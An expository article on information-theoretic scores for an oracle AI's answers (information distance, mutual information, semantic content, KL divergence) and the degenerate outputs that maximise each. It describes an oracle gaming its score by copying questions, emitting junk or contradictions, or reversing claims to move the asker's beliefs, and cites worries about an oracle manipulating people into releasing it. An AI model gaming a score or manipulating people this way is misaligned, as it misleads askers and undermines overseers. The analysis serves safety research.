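# Information-theoretic scores of answer quality and their degenerate optima

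## What is an oracle AI, and why score its answers in bits?

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. It has no body, no money and no control over other machines, so its answers have effects only when people read them and act on them. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and rationality, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) judged in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, since a clever enough system could manipulate people through its answers.

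Researchers still use the idea of an oracle AI. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models the AI as an oracle to study conflicts between the things people want from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a formal safety case for a closely related system that learns to approximate the right probabilities for statements in ordinary language and does not choose its outputs to bring about any outcome.

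Confinement limits what an oracle can do but doesn't determine which output it should return. Anyone who builds or trains an oracle must specify what makes one output better than another, usually with an answer score. This is a function that gives each possible output a number, which the oracle makes as large as it can. The asker is the person or model whose question the oracle is answering. The target is the fact the question is about, treated as a variable with several possible values.

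Good scores already exist for some questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle that predicts a quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, by naming a number o. Once the price is known, an automatic system scores the oracle −(F − o)². This is a proper scoring rule, which for a numerical forecast means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. An oracle that gives even odds to prices of 10 and 20 faces an expected penalty of 25 if it names 15 and 50 if it names 10 or 20, so it names 15.

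The method needs a question that somebody can specify completely and an outcome that somebody later measures. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment in the cases that determine the oracle's reward. When success is relative, as in choosing a research project to fund, they suggest also funding a random project and scoring the oracle on the difference between the two. (Their main worry is that an oracle might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it, and they also discuss predictions that influence their own outcome. Both problems are separate from defining a good answer.) The method doesn't help with a question like why a bridge fell down, because the answer comes in words, many different answers are true, and a few of the true ones are much more useful than the rest.

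### Informative accuracy

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss the general case as the problem of finding an accuracy metric. They want informative accuracy from an oracle, which differs from strict truth. For example, an oracle asked about an election could respond with a list of the positions of atoms. Every entry could be correct, and the list might even determine the result when combined with enough physics, but it would not answer the question.

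Pressing harder for truth makes matters worse, because an oracle tuned too far in that direction, they warn, will answer "undetermined". Suppose a correct name scores 1 point, a wrong name loses 99, and "undetermined" scores 0. An oracle that is 98% sure of the winner has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1 for naming the candidate, so it answers "undetermined". It will name someone only when its confidence passes 99%, which few elections allow. The builder can lower the penalty to make the oracle guess more freely, but the oracle can't learn from any penalty setting that the asker wanted a name and had no use for facts about atoms.

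Judging whether an answer is informative in the right way requires understanding what people mean by their questions and how much detail they expect. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call this problem AI-complete, meaning about as hard as building a human-level AI, and leave it open. This is a difficulty for builders, who need the score before the system exists.

### The appeal of bits

Information theory seems to offer a way around the difficulty. Its unit, the bit, is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A score in bits can use the same rules for any subject. The winner of an election between two evenly matched candidates, the sex of an unborn child and the outcome of a coin toss each carry about one bit of information.

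Such a score also seems to need no list of human values. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, makes the general argument. It observes that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Any one group's values would take a great deal of text to describe, and the oracle's designers can leave all of it out.

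Not everyone accepts this. In a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, reported in the LessWrong entry, any oracle with goals of its own acts on the world through its answers, so it is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. That objection concerns the oracle's motives more than the quality of its answers, but human values also affect, in a more limited way, what counts as a good answer. A question about an election is normally about who wins, not the average age of the voters, because people care who wins. With a score in bits, whoever chooses the target makes that judgment. Once the target is fixed, the score is meant to need no further input about human concerns.

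*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that training a system by reward is easier than writing out its goal, but a written goal is easier to check than the complicated result of training. A score in bits is a formula, so we can study it on paper before any machine runs it.

The strongest attraction of bits is that they seem to measure informativeness itself. The answer "undetermined" leaves the asker knowing no more than before, and information theory can give it zero. The list of atoms contains an enormous number of bits, but almost none bear on the election, and the theory has a quantity for that too. But Claude Shannon, who founded the subject in 1948, wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem," in a passage quoted in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004). He wanted to know how many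 binary digits it takes to send a message down a wire, which doesn't depend on what the message means or whether it is true.

### Eight boxes and a record of coin flips

A small example puts a number on each basic quantity. A coin is in one of eight boxes, all equally likely, and the asker wants to know which. The target is the box number, which here is 6. There is also a record of 1,000 flips of a fair coin. The record is unrelated to the boxes, and nobody asked about it.

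The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so less likely outcomes have higher surprisal. Finding the coin in box 6 has probability 1/8 and so a surprisal of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Three is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the coin if each question halves the remaining boxes.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a variable, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

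H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If a coin is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, every outcome has a surprisal of 3 bits, so the entropy is also 3 bits. If the coin were in box 1 half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven, the entropy would fall to about 2.4 bits, since an asker who guessed box 1 first would be right half the time. Shannon showed that the shortest possible code for such a variable uses an average of between H and H + 1 bits per outcome, where H is the entropy.

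Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Let Y be the report of an oracle that always states, correctly, which half of the row of boxes holds the coin. Four boxes remain after the report, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The record of flips has an entropy of 1,000 bits, but because it is independent of the boxes its mutual information with the target is zero.

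Mutual information is an average over the possible messages. It is never negative, but Grünwald and Vitányi show that a single message can leave its recipient more uncertain than before. For example, a machine part that works 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. Nine times in ten, a test reports "fine" and the part certainly works, while one time in ten it reports "unclear" and the part is equally likely to work or not. An "unclear" report raises the recipient's uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, but on average the test still reduces uncertainty by about 0.19 bits. Mutual information therefore describes how an oracle answers across all possible cases and does not directly score a single answer.

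Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A string of 1,000 zeros has a very short program, about 17 bits plus a fixed overhead, because the program needs little more than the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one such record in a thousand can have a program ten or more bits shorter than the record.

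Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can give very different values for the same message. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source that only ever sends one of two books has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the books are. Entropy measures only the uncertainty about which book will be sent, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest description of the book's text. But for a reasonably simple source, the average complexity of the outputs is close to the source's entropy.

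The conditional version, K(x|y), lets the program read a second string y without counting y toward the program's length. The record of flips has a complexity of about 1,000 bits by itself and about 600 bits given its own first 400 flips. Given the entire record, the complexity is close to zero, since the program only has to copy it. The difference between K(x) and K(x|y) measures how much information y contains about x, and it corresponds to mutual information for individual strings. Andrei Kolmogorov illustrated the idea with a map. A map contains a good deal of information about a region, but the fine structure of its paper and ink, which would take far more bits to describe, is unrelated to the fine structure of the ground.

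K has two limitations as a score. No program can compute it for arbitrary strings, so in practice people have to use a substitute, such as a compression program. Its value also depends on the programming language, up to a constant that does not grow with the string. That constant may hardly matter for a record of 1,000 flips, but it can easily exceed the 3 bits at stake in an answer as short as "box 6".

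The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing a message cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. For any rule T that turns a message Y into another message,

I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

If Y names the true box, it shares 3 bits with the target. A rule that reduces each box number to "1 to 4" or "5 to 8" cuts this to 1 bit. A rule that replaces each number with its own letter leaves it at exactly 3 bits, because mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not their names. Rewriting an answer by a reversible rule like this is called recoding. The theorem holds whether or not a reader can undo the recoding, and however much computing that would take. Grünwald and Vitányi also prove a version for individual strings, in which processing can increase the shared information by at most the length of the program that does it, up to an additive constant.

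An oracle asked for the location of the coin might return any of six outputs:

| Output | Wording | What it gives an ordinary asker |
|---|---|---|
| The true box | "Box 6" | The complete answer, 3 bits |
| A true half | "One of boxes 5 to 8" | A partial answer, 1 bit |
| A false box | "Box 3" | A mistaken belief |
| The question repeated | "Which box holds the coin?" | Nothing new |
| The record of flips | 1,000 results in order | About 1,000 bits, none of them about the box |
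| The true box in code | A letter that stands for box 6 | Nothing, unless the asker has the key |

A sensible person would rank "Box 6" first and "One of boxes 5 to 8" second. The other four answers are useless or worse, and an adequate score must rank them all below the first two.

### Judging a score at its maximum

A degenerate optimum of an answer score is an output that gets the highest possible score but is useless as an answer. This is a problem even when a useful output ties with it, because the score then gives the oracle no incentive to choose the useful one.

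A score can rise with human ratings across a few thousand ordinary answers and still reward such outputs, so builders can't rule them out by testing the score this way. Suppose, as a deliberately crude example, that the score is the number of bits needed to write the output in an efficient code. "One of boxes 5 to 8" takes 1 bit because it picks one half out of two, and "Box 6" takes 3 bits because it picks one box out of eight. The score tracks quality perfectly on these ordinary answers, but an oracle that maximises it will return the record of flips, which scores 1,000 bits, or a longer record if it can find one.

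This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. The mildest is regression to the mean. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays somewhat worse than the general trend would suggest, though probably still better than average. The boxes illustrate extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation reaches cases where score and quality no longer go together. Weak optimisation may not reveal the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example: if longer answers are always better in the data used to train a model to score answers, the model may learn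 to score longer answers higher without limit, and selecting for high scores eventually stops improving the answers.

Whether such selection stops helping or does harm depends on how extreme the errors in the score can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses the true goal among outputs whose scores pass an ever higher threshold. When large errors are common enough relative to large values of the goal, the link between score and goal disappears as the threshold rises. When they are more common still, further optimisation makes the goal worse. The crude score for the boxes is an extreme case because it has no upper limit, while no answer to the asker's question can be worth more than 3 bits.

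One could also ask the oracle to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilisation, in which the system draws at random from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted set of outputs instead of taking the single best. If the score is off by at most c on average over the trusted set, the expected overestimate for the chosen output is at most c/f. If c is 0.1 bits, drawing from the top half limits the expected overestimate to 0.2 bits, which is tolerable. Drawing from the top hundredth limits it only to 10 bits, which is over three times what the whole question is worth. Quantilisation may be a sensible precaution, but it does not fix a bad score. Its guarantee weakens as the selection becomes strong enough to be useful, and someone still has to supply the trusted set and estimate c.

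So the useful test of a score is to find which of all possible outputs gets the most points. When the score is a formula, this often takes only a few lines of algebra. Proposals for scoring answers in bits come in three kinds. The first scores how close the answer is to the question, measured by how well each compresses the other. The second scores how much the answer reduces the asker's uncertainty about the target. The third scores how much better a reader can predict something with the answer than without it. The reader is the person or model that interprets the answer when it is scored, and need not be the asker.

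## Why does a copy of the question win when answers are scored by closeness to it?

A good answer is closely related to its question. "Seattle" suits a question about a city on a lake, but not one about when a laboratory was founded. Several research groups have therefore ranked possible answers by their distance from the question, scoring each as minus that distance so that the nearest answer wins.

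### Information distance

Bennett, Gacs and colleagues (1998), in *Information distance*, defined the distance between two strings x and y as the length of the shortest program that turns each of them into the other:

E₀(x,y) = min { length of p : p turns x into y and also turns y into x }.

By this measure a photograph is very close to its negative, since the short instruction "invert every pixel" converts either one into the other. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, contrast this with a blank canvas and the *Mona Lisa*. A program that turns the canvas into the painting must contain a full description of the painting, while the reverse is easy because the program only has to wipe everything out. A distance has to be the same in both directions, and E₀ achieves this by counting the harder one. Up to a small logarithmic term,

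E₀(x,y) = max { K(x|y), K(y|x) },

where K(x|y) is the conditional complexity of x given y. The quantity on the right is the max distance.

A program that converts both ways can't be shorter than the shortest program for the harder direction, but it need not be much longer. For example, converting between two unrelated records of 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits in each direction. A single 1,000-bit list that marks, flip by flip, whether the records agree is enough for both directions, because together with either record it yields the other.

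Raw distances can mislead when objects differ in size. Vitányi and colleagues give the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome has about 4.8 million bases, and a sister species whose genome has only 1.8 million. The difference in length dominates the distance between them, so the sister species comes out closer to a remote organism with 2.18 million bases. Dividing by the complexity of the more complex string corrects for this and gives the normalised information distance:

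max { K(x|y), K(y|x) } / max { K(x), K(y) }.

It runs from 0 for identical strings to 1 for strings with nothing in common.

### How QUANTA measured closeness

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2007), in *Information distance from a question to an answer*, applied the idea in QUANTA, a system that answered factual questions from the web. Since no program can compute K, they needed a substitute, and one substitute is to count web pages. A term that appears on one page in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, so an efficient code could represent it in about 10 bits, and that figure can stand in for its complexity. In terms of page counts, the normalised information distance becomes the normalised web distance:

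log (pages with the more common term / pages with both terms) / log (pages in the index / pages with the rarer term).

Page counts also supply the world knowledge that a bare program lacks. Without them, printing "Seattle" after reading a question about Lake Washington takes about as many bits as printing any other city of similar length. But the counts reflect what people write. Vitányi (2012), in *Information Distance*, warns that the method can recover common viewpoints but not true facts absent from common knowledge.

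In February 2008 Vitányi and colleagues tried two versions of the distance on the question "Which city is Lake Washington by?", using a popular search engine to measure how far "Lake Washington" was from each of three cities:

| City | Normalised web distance | Normalised min web distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bellevue | 0.4658 | 0.4496 |
| Seattle | 0.5716 | 0.4281 |
| Dallas | 0.8302 | 0.7746 |

Bellevue and Seattle are both correct, but Vitányi and colleagues preferred Seattle as the better-known city, and the first measure, the max distance, ranks it second. This measure uses the harder direction of prediction, which here is predicting the lake from the city. Most pages about Seattle have nothing to do with Lake Washington, so the lake is hard to predict from Seattle. Bellevue is less famous, and the lake makes up a larger part of what people write about it, so Bellevue scores as closer.

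QUANTA's designers therefore switched to the easier direction. They divided the conversion between a question and an answer into three parts: a shared program p that does the converting, a string r for whatever in the answer is irrelevant to the question, and a string q for whatever in the question is irrelevant to the answer. Only p counts toward the distance. Up to a logarithmic term, the result is the min distance,

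min { K(x|y), K(y|x) },

and dividing it by min { K(x), K(y) } gives the normalised min distance. In terms of pages, the numerator now measures how surprising it is to find Seattle on a page about the lake, which is not very surprising.

Switching from the normalised max distance to the normalised min distance also improved other answers. For "When was CERN founded?", the max distance selected "52 years ago", which was correct in 2006 but soon outdated, while the min distance selected "1954". Normalising also helped. For "Who is the greatest scientist of all?", the unnormalised max distance selected "God", because "God" appears on far more web pages than "Newton". The normalised min distance selected "Newton". A very common term has a short code, so dividing by the smaller of the two complexities increases its distance from the question. Vitányi and colleagues report that in experiments both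 unnormalised distances performed about 8% worse than the normalised min distance.

If the system compares "Alan Turing" with London, Wilmslow and Paris, the comparison is the same whether the asker wants to know where he was born or where he died. QUANTA's designers therefore added a condition c, such as the phrase "is born in", which every program in the formula can read without it counting toward the program's length. K(x) becomes K(x|c), for example, and K(x|y) becomes K(x|y,c). Someone or something first has to extract the right condition from the question, which Vitányi and colleagues say takes some sophistication.

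Someone or something has to extract the right condition from the question first, which Vitányi and colleagues say takes some sophistication.

### The best output under each version

An oracle can return any string, and lower distances are better. Suppose a question takes 100 bits to describe, and the correct answer, "Seattle", takes 20 bits alone and 15 bits given the question. Suppose a trivial operation, such as copying a string, cutting off its end or printing nothing, takes 2 bits, which we can ignore next to larger amounts.

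| Output | Max distance | Normalised max | Min distance | Normalised min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Nothing (the empty string) | 100 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| The question and 300 random bits | 300 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.02 |
| "Seattle" | 95 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.75 |

A copy of the question scores best or ties for best in every column. If A = Q, then K(A|Q) and K(Q|A) are both the length of a program that copies its input, which is a small constant that doesn't depend on the question. No output can score better by more than a constant.

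The correct answer does badly under the max distance because it is short. Anyone who has a program for A, and another that recovers Q from A, can combine them to print Q. So K(Q) is at most about K(A) + K(Q|A), and it follows that for an answer simpler than the question

normalised max distance ≥ 1 − K(A)/K(Q), approximately.

The distance between a 20-bit answer and a 100-bit question can't fall below about 0.8, however good the answer is. An answer has to contain more of the question to get closer to 0.

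Switching to the min distance removes this penalty on short answers but admits new degenerate optima. When A is the empty string, K(A|Q) is a small constant because printing nothing is trivial whatever the question, so the empty string scores about as well as the copy. Normalising, which moved "God" behind "Newton", also rules out the empty string. It divides by the empty string's own complexity, another small constant, so the ratio comes out near 1.

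Even with normalising, the question followed by junk still scores well. Let A be Q, then a marker, then any string J. Deleting everything after the marker recovers Q from A, so K(Q|A) is a small constant. The smaller of the two complexities is K(Q), because A contains Q and can't be much simpler. The normalised min distance is therefore a small constant divided by K(Q), as it is for the copy, even if J is very long and consists of random bits or a false answer. "Which city is Lake Washington by? Dallas" and the same question followed by "Seattle" both get near-perfect scores.

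Vitányi and colleagues avoid a related problem by requiring p, q and r together to be no longer than the information distance between the two strings. Without this limit, r could be the whole answer and q the whole question, and a program p of constant size could print one of its inputs. Every string would then be at almost no distance from every other. The limit still allows an answer that copies the question and adds junk. If the answer is the question followed by 300 random bits, r is the 300 bits, q is empty and p is trivial. The total is about 300 bits, which is also the information distance between the two strings, so the limit is satisfied. The min distance does not count the junk because its designers intended it to ignore irrelevant information.

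The min distance also violates the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that the direct route between two points is no longer than any detour. The lecture slides *Information Distance from a Question to an Answer* illustrate this with a centaur, which is close to both a man and a horse, although the man and the horse are far apart. Vitányi and colleagues accept the violation, since a system that searches the web works with partial information anyway. An oracle could exploit it on a large scale. Suppose it returns the same list of a million questions to everyone who asks one of them, without reading what they asked. An index of about 20 bits picks out any one question, so the list is within about 20 bits of all of them. For a 100-bit question, the normalised min distance is about 0.2, far better than the 0.75 for "Seattle".

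Banning literal copies would achieve little, because the question spelled backwards or written in Morse code is only a few bits further away. Reversible changes like these barely increase the distance, which is why a photograph is close to its negative. Removing this property would defeat the purpose of using the distance. Requiring an answer to contain at least n bits of new information, K(A|Q) ≥ n, doesn't help either. The max distance is then at least n, and the question followed by n random bits reaches that minimum, up to small terms.

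A copy of the question is the unique best output under the max distance and every other distance in a broad class. These are the distances that a computer can approximate from above, that limit how many strings can lie near any given string, and that equal zero when two strings are identical and only then. Supporters of information distance can point to a theorem that for every distance D in this class, there is a constant c such that the max distance never exceeds D by more than c. So texts that are close under any of these distances are also close under the max distance. *New Information Distance Measure and Its Application in Question Answering System* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2008) claims that its distance from a question to an answer is provably better than any other feasible definition. But the theorem is about similarity, and a good answer need not resemble its question, so being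 the best member of this class doesn't make a distance a good answer score.

### Candidates from outside the score

QUANTA avoided these problems because it used the distance only to pick an answer from a set of candidates, not from all possible strings. Other parts of the system analysed the question, queried search engines and generated the candidates.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2008), in *Answer Validation by Information Distance Calculation*, describe a closely related test in more detail. Their question-answering system extracted 20 candidates for each of 109 factual questions, and the researchers added the correct answer by hand when it was missing. They measured each candidate's distance from a key phrase in the question, such as "the telegraph", instead of from the whole question. With page counts from Google, the conditional normalised min distance ranked a correct answer first for 69.7%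 of the questions. ARANEA, an open-source system that scores candidates by word frequencies, did so for 42.2%. If each list held one correct answer, picking at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the distance helps identify correct answers. The lecture slides give higher figures for 109 benchmark questions, 75% for QUANTA and 54% for ARANEA. Because ARANEA's two results differ by about 12 points, it is safer to compare systems within each test than across the two.

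If the phrase "Lake Washington" had been among the candidates in the earlier example, it would have won. When the two terms are identical, the page counts for each term and for both together are equal, so the web distance is 0 in both versions, compared with 0.4281 for Seattle. Under the min version, the word "Washington" would also score 0, because every page with the full phrase contains that word.

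The added condition also gave some protection. Li and colleagues turned each question into a set of sentence patterns with a gap for the candidate, so that "When was the telegraph invented?" became "the telegraph was invented in" followed by a year. The score then depended largely on how often people had written "the telegraph was invented in 1837" rather than the same sentence with another date. A copy fails when the search engine looks for the exact sentence, because almost no one writes "the telegraph was invented in the telegraph". But Li and colleagues also used looser patterns, which only required the words to appear on the same page. Under those, the candidate "the telegraph" adds no requirement beyond those already set by the key phrase and pattern, so its distance falls back to about 0.

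Choosing the best of 20 plausible candidates is a weak form of optimisation. The accuracy figures show that the distance ranks cities, names and dates fairly well once another system has found them. They are not evidence that an oracle trained to minimise the same distance over every string it could produce would give good answers.

### Mutual information between question and answer

Shannon's theory gives the same result for an oracle's answers on average. Suppose the score is the mutual information between the question Q and the answer A:

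I(Q;A) = H(Q) − H(Q|A).

The remaining uncertainty H(Q|A) can't be negative, so the score can't exceed H(Q), the entropy of the question. If A = Q, then H(Q|A) = 0 and the copy reaches this bound. Any other output that identifies the question also reaches it, such as the question followed by junk.

True answers can score much lower than a copy of the question. Suppose an asker is equally likely to ask where a coin, a key, a ring or a stamp is, so that H(Q) = 2 bits. The coin and the key are always in box 6, and the ring and the stamp are always in box 2. A truthful oracle answers "Box 6" to two of the questions and "Box 2" to the other two. Each answer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which question was asked, so the oracle scores 1 bit. An oracle that names a different wrong box for each object scores 2 bits, as much as one that repeats the question. If each object is instead equally likely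 to be in any box, a truthful answer is equally likely to name any box, whatever the question was. The mutual information between question and answer is then zero, even though every answer correctly tells the asker where the object is.

Researchers have used this kind of objective for a practical purpose all the same. Jiwei Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wanted to cure chat systems of bland replies. Systems that chose the most probable reply to a message tended to say "I don't know" to almost anything, because that reply is fairly probable after almost any message. The researchers instead scored a reply by how much more probable the message made it:

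log p(A|Q) − log p(A).

The score is the reply's surprisal in general minus its surprisal after the message. Its average over messages and replies is the mutual information between them. In an invented example, "I don't know" has a surprisal of 6 bits both in general and after the message, so it scores 0. A specific reply about a train has a surprisal of 20 bits in general and 10 after a message about travel, so it scores 10.

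The same subtraction can give nonsense a high score. A garbled reply that mentions trains might have a surprisal of 60 bits in general and 40 after the message, and so score 20, twice as much as the sensible reply. Jiwei Li and colleagues gave the general term a weight λ below 1, which in principle should restore the balance. With λ = ½, the garbled reply scores −10 and the sensible one wins with 0, ahead of the third reply at −3. But they found that the method still chose some ungrammatical replies. One fix was to penalize general probability only in the first few words, which most affect whether a reply will be bland.

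Another fix used Bayes' rule, by which the weighted score is equal, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the reply, to

(1 − λ) log p(A|Q) + λ log p(Q|A).

The system first generated a list of probable replies, then reranked them using p(Q|A), the probability of the message given the reply. On two conversation datasets, the mutual-information methods gave more varied replies and did better in human evaluations. p(Q|A) has the familiar weakness of rewarding copies, since few replies make a message easier to guess than a repetition of it. Here too, much of the protection came from generating the candidates without that term. They came from a model trained on human conversation, and people seldom respond to a message by repeating it word for word.

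### Later uses of the distance

Language models now approximate K much better than page counts or ordinary compression programs do. In *Approximating Human-Like Few-shot Learning with GPT-based Compression*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2023) estimate the complexity of a text by adding up a language model's surprisal at each token (a word or piece of a word). To estimate K(x|y), they give the model y as context first. Each sum is the length the text would have under an efficient code based on the model's predictions. With Llama 2 7B, the method compressed a standard collection of text by a factor of 15.56, against 9.33 for the previous best method.

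Huang and colleagues use these estimates in the max and min formulas and in a third formula that averages the two directions. They use the distances to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, to classify texts and to rank documents by relevance to a query. In each case people supply the texts and the model only compares them. A better estimate of K would not remove the degenerate optima, because the derivations above hold for K itself. A language model that has just read a question usually assigns high probability to a repeat of it, so a document that merely repeated the query would rank at or near the top by min distance.

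*Question Classification by Approximating Semantics* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2015) measures the distance between two questions instead of between a question and an answer. Its data come from over 35 million question-answer pairs. When a user asks "How many people live in Canada?", the system looks for the nearest stored question, such as "What is the population of Canada?", and can return the answer stored with it. An exact copy of the user's question is now the best possible match, which is what the designers want. The distance does not measure the quality of the stored answer, which depends on who wrote it. A related approach compares answers with each other and gives the program the question as input without counting it towards the program's length, so repeating the question does not improve the score.

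## What wins when an answer is scored by how much it tells the asker?

A score for closeness to the question is highest for a copy of the question, which tells the asker nothing. A natural fix is to score what the answer adds. The simplest such score measures how much information the answer contains, regardless of who reads it. Three others measure how far the answer moves the asker's beliefs, how much of the asker's uncertainty about the question it removes, and how much it raises the probability the asker gives to the true answer. Each of these three rules out a useless output that wins under the score before it.

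### How much the answer says

Shannon had left meaning out of his theory. Two philosophers, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, tried to measure it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* still takes their theory as the natural starting point for the subject. Their idea is that a sentence says something by ruling out possibilities. They imagine a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. These six yes-or-no facts allow 2⁶ = 64 complete descriptions of the community. The sentence "a is a young man and b is a young woman" is compatible with 4 of them and rules out the other 60. The amount of content in a sentence i is

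cont(i) = 1 − m(i),

where m(i) is the probability of i before any evidence comes in. If all 64 descriptions are equally probable, the sentence about a and b has a content of 60/64, or about 0.94.

In the example of the coin and the eight boxes, "One of boxes 5 to 8" has a content of 0.5 and "Box 6" has 0.875, so the more specific answer correctly scores higher. "The coin is in one of the eight boxes" has a content of 0 because the asker already knew that. But the false answer "Box 3" also has 0.875, and "The coin is in box 6 and not in box 6" has the maximum content of 1 because it rules out every box. A contradiction is therefore the degenerate optimum of this score. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, writing that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". They did not intend information to imply truth, so they also counted a false sentence with high content as highly informative.

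At the other end of the scale, "17 × 19 = 323" has no content, since it holds in every possible description. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assumed an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. A real asker who hasn't done the multiplication learns something from the answer, but the measure still scores it zero.

Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, called the result about contradictions the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. By their measure "a triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon". One could simply declare that contradictions score zero, but Floridi thinks the fault lies deeper. In his view false information is not information at all, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. His own measure starts from the actual situation and gives each sentence a discrepancy θ from it:

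- An exact truth has θ = 0.
- For a vaguer truth, θ is the fraction of possible situations that the sentence leaves open, which reaches 1 for a sentence that is true whatever happens.
- For a falsehood, θ is minus the fraction of its elementary claims that are wrong, and for a contradiction it is −1.

The sentence's informativeness is then 1 − θ². Contradictions and empty truths score 0, "Box 6" scores 1, and "One of boxes 5 to 8" scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

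False answers that name a box are harder to score. Three elementary facts locate a box: whether it is in the right half of the row, whether it is in the right-hand pair of that half, and whether its number is even. "Box 3" gets all three wrong and scores 0. "Box 5" gets only the last one wrong, so θ = −1/3 and it scores about 0.89, more than the true answer that names only the correct half. Floridi defends this kind of ranking with the example of a library containing nine people, where "there are ten people" is false but may be more useful than the true statement "there is someone". This is sensible for a head count, but an asker who opens box 5 finds nothing. Renumbering the boxes would also change which wrong answers score well.

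*Does semantic information need to be truthful?* (*Synthese*) replies that information can be false and that only being informative requires truth. For someone building an oracle, the dispute is mostly about words, because the builder wants informative answers under either definition. The score therefore has to depend on the facts, and cont does not.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's other measure, inf, is log₂(1/m(i)), the surprisal of what the sentence claims. A contradiction scores infinitely many bits. If the builder bans contradictions, inf ranks the outputs in the same order as the crude score based on code length, so the record of coin flips wins again.

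Researchers who build agents that explore on their own have met the same problem. One way to make an agent explore is to reward it for prediction error, so that it seeks out whatever its model of the world predicts badly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe how this fails in the "noisy TV" problem, which they trace to a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber. The agent gets stuck in front of a screen of static, which is always unpredictable, because prediction error does not separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it can't. The usual fixes reward a change in the agent instead, such as information gain (how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs) or compression progress (how much an observation helps the agent shorten its description of all its data).

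### How far the asker's beliefs move

The standard measure of how far beliefs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the asker gave each possibility x a probability p(x) before the answer and q(x) after it, the divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x)).

The score is zero if the answer leaves the asker's probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise. It is also the average number of bits per outcome that the asker would waste by using a code designed for the old probabilities when the new ones are correct.

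Let the asker be someone who trusts the oracle a good deal but not completely. After hearing a box named, this asker gives it a probability of 93% and gives each of the other seven 1%. Before the answer every box had 12.5%. The divergence is

0.93 × log₂(0.93/0.125) + 7 × 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.125) ≈ 2.693 − 0.255 ≈ 2.44 bits.

The score does not depend on where the coin is. "Box 3" and "Box 6" each shift the asker's beliefs by 2.44 bits, so an oracle that names boxes at random scores as well as one that always names the right box.

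A record of 1,000 fair coin flips still wins if the score covers everything the asker has beliefs about. Before reading the record, the asker gave that exact sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the asker believes the record, that probability rises to 1, so the divergence of the new beliefs from the old is 1,000 bits. Information gain keeps an exploring agent from seeking out static only because researchers measure it over beliefs that static can't inform, such as general hypotheses about how the world works.

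Scoring by belief change has another flaw when the oracle can send several messages and each is scored. Suppose it says "Box 3", then "Sorry, box 6", then "No, box 3 after all", and the asker believes each message as readily as the last. Each reversal moves 92 percentage points of probability from one box to another, a divergence of about 6 bits. The oracle can keep earning about 6 bits per message by reversing itself for as long as the asker believes it.

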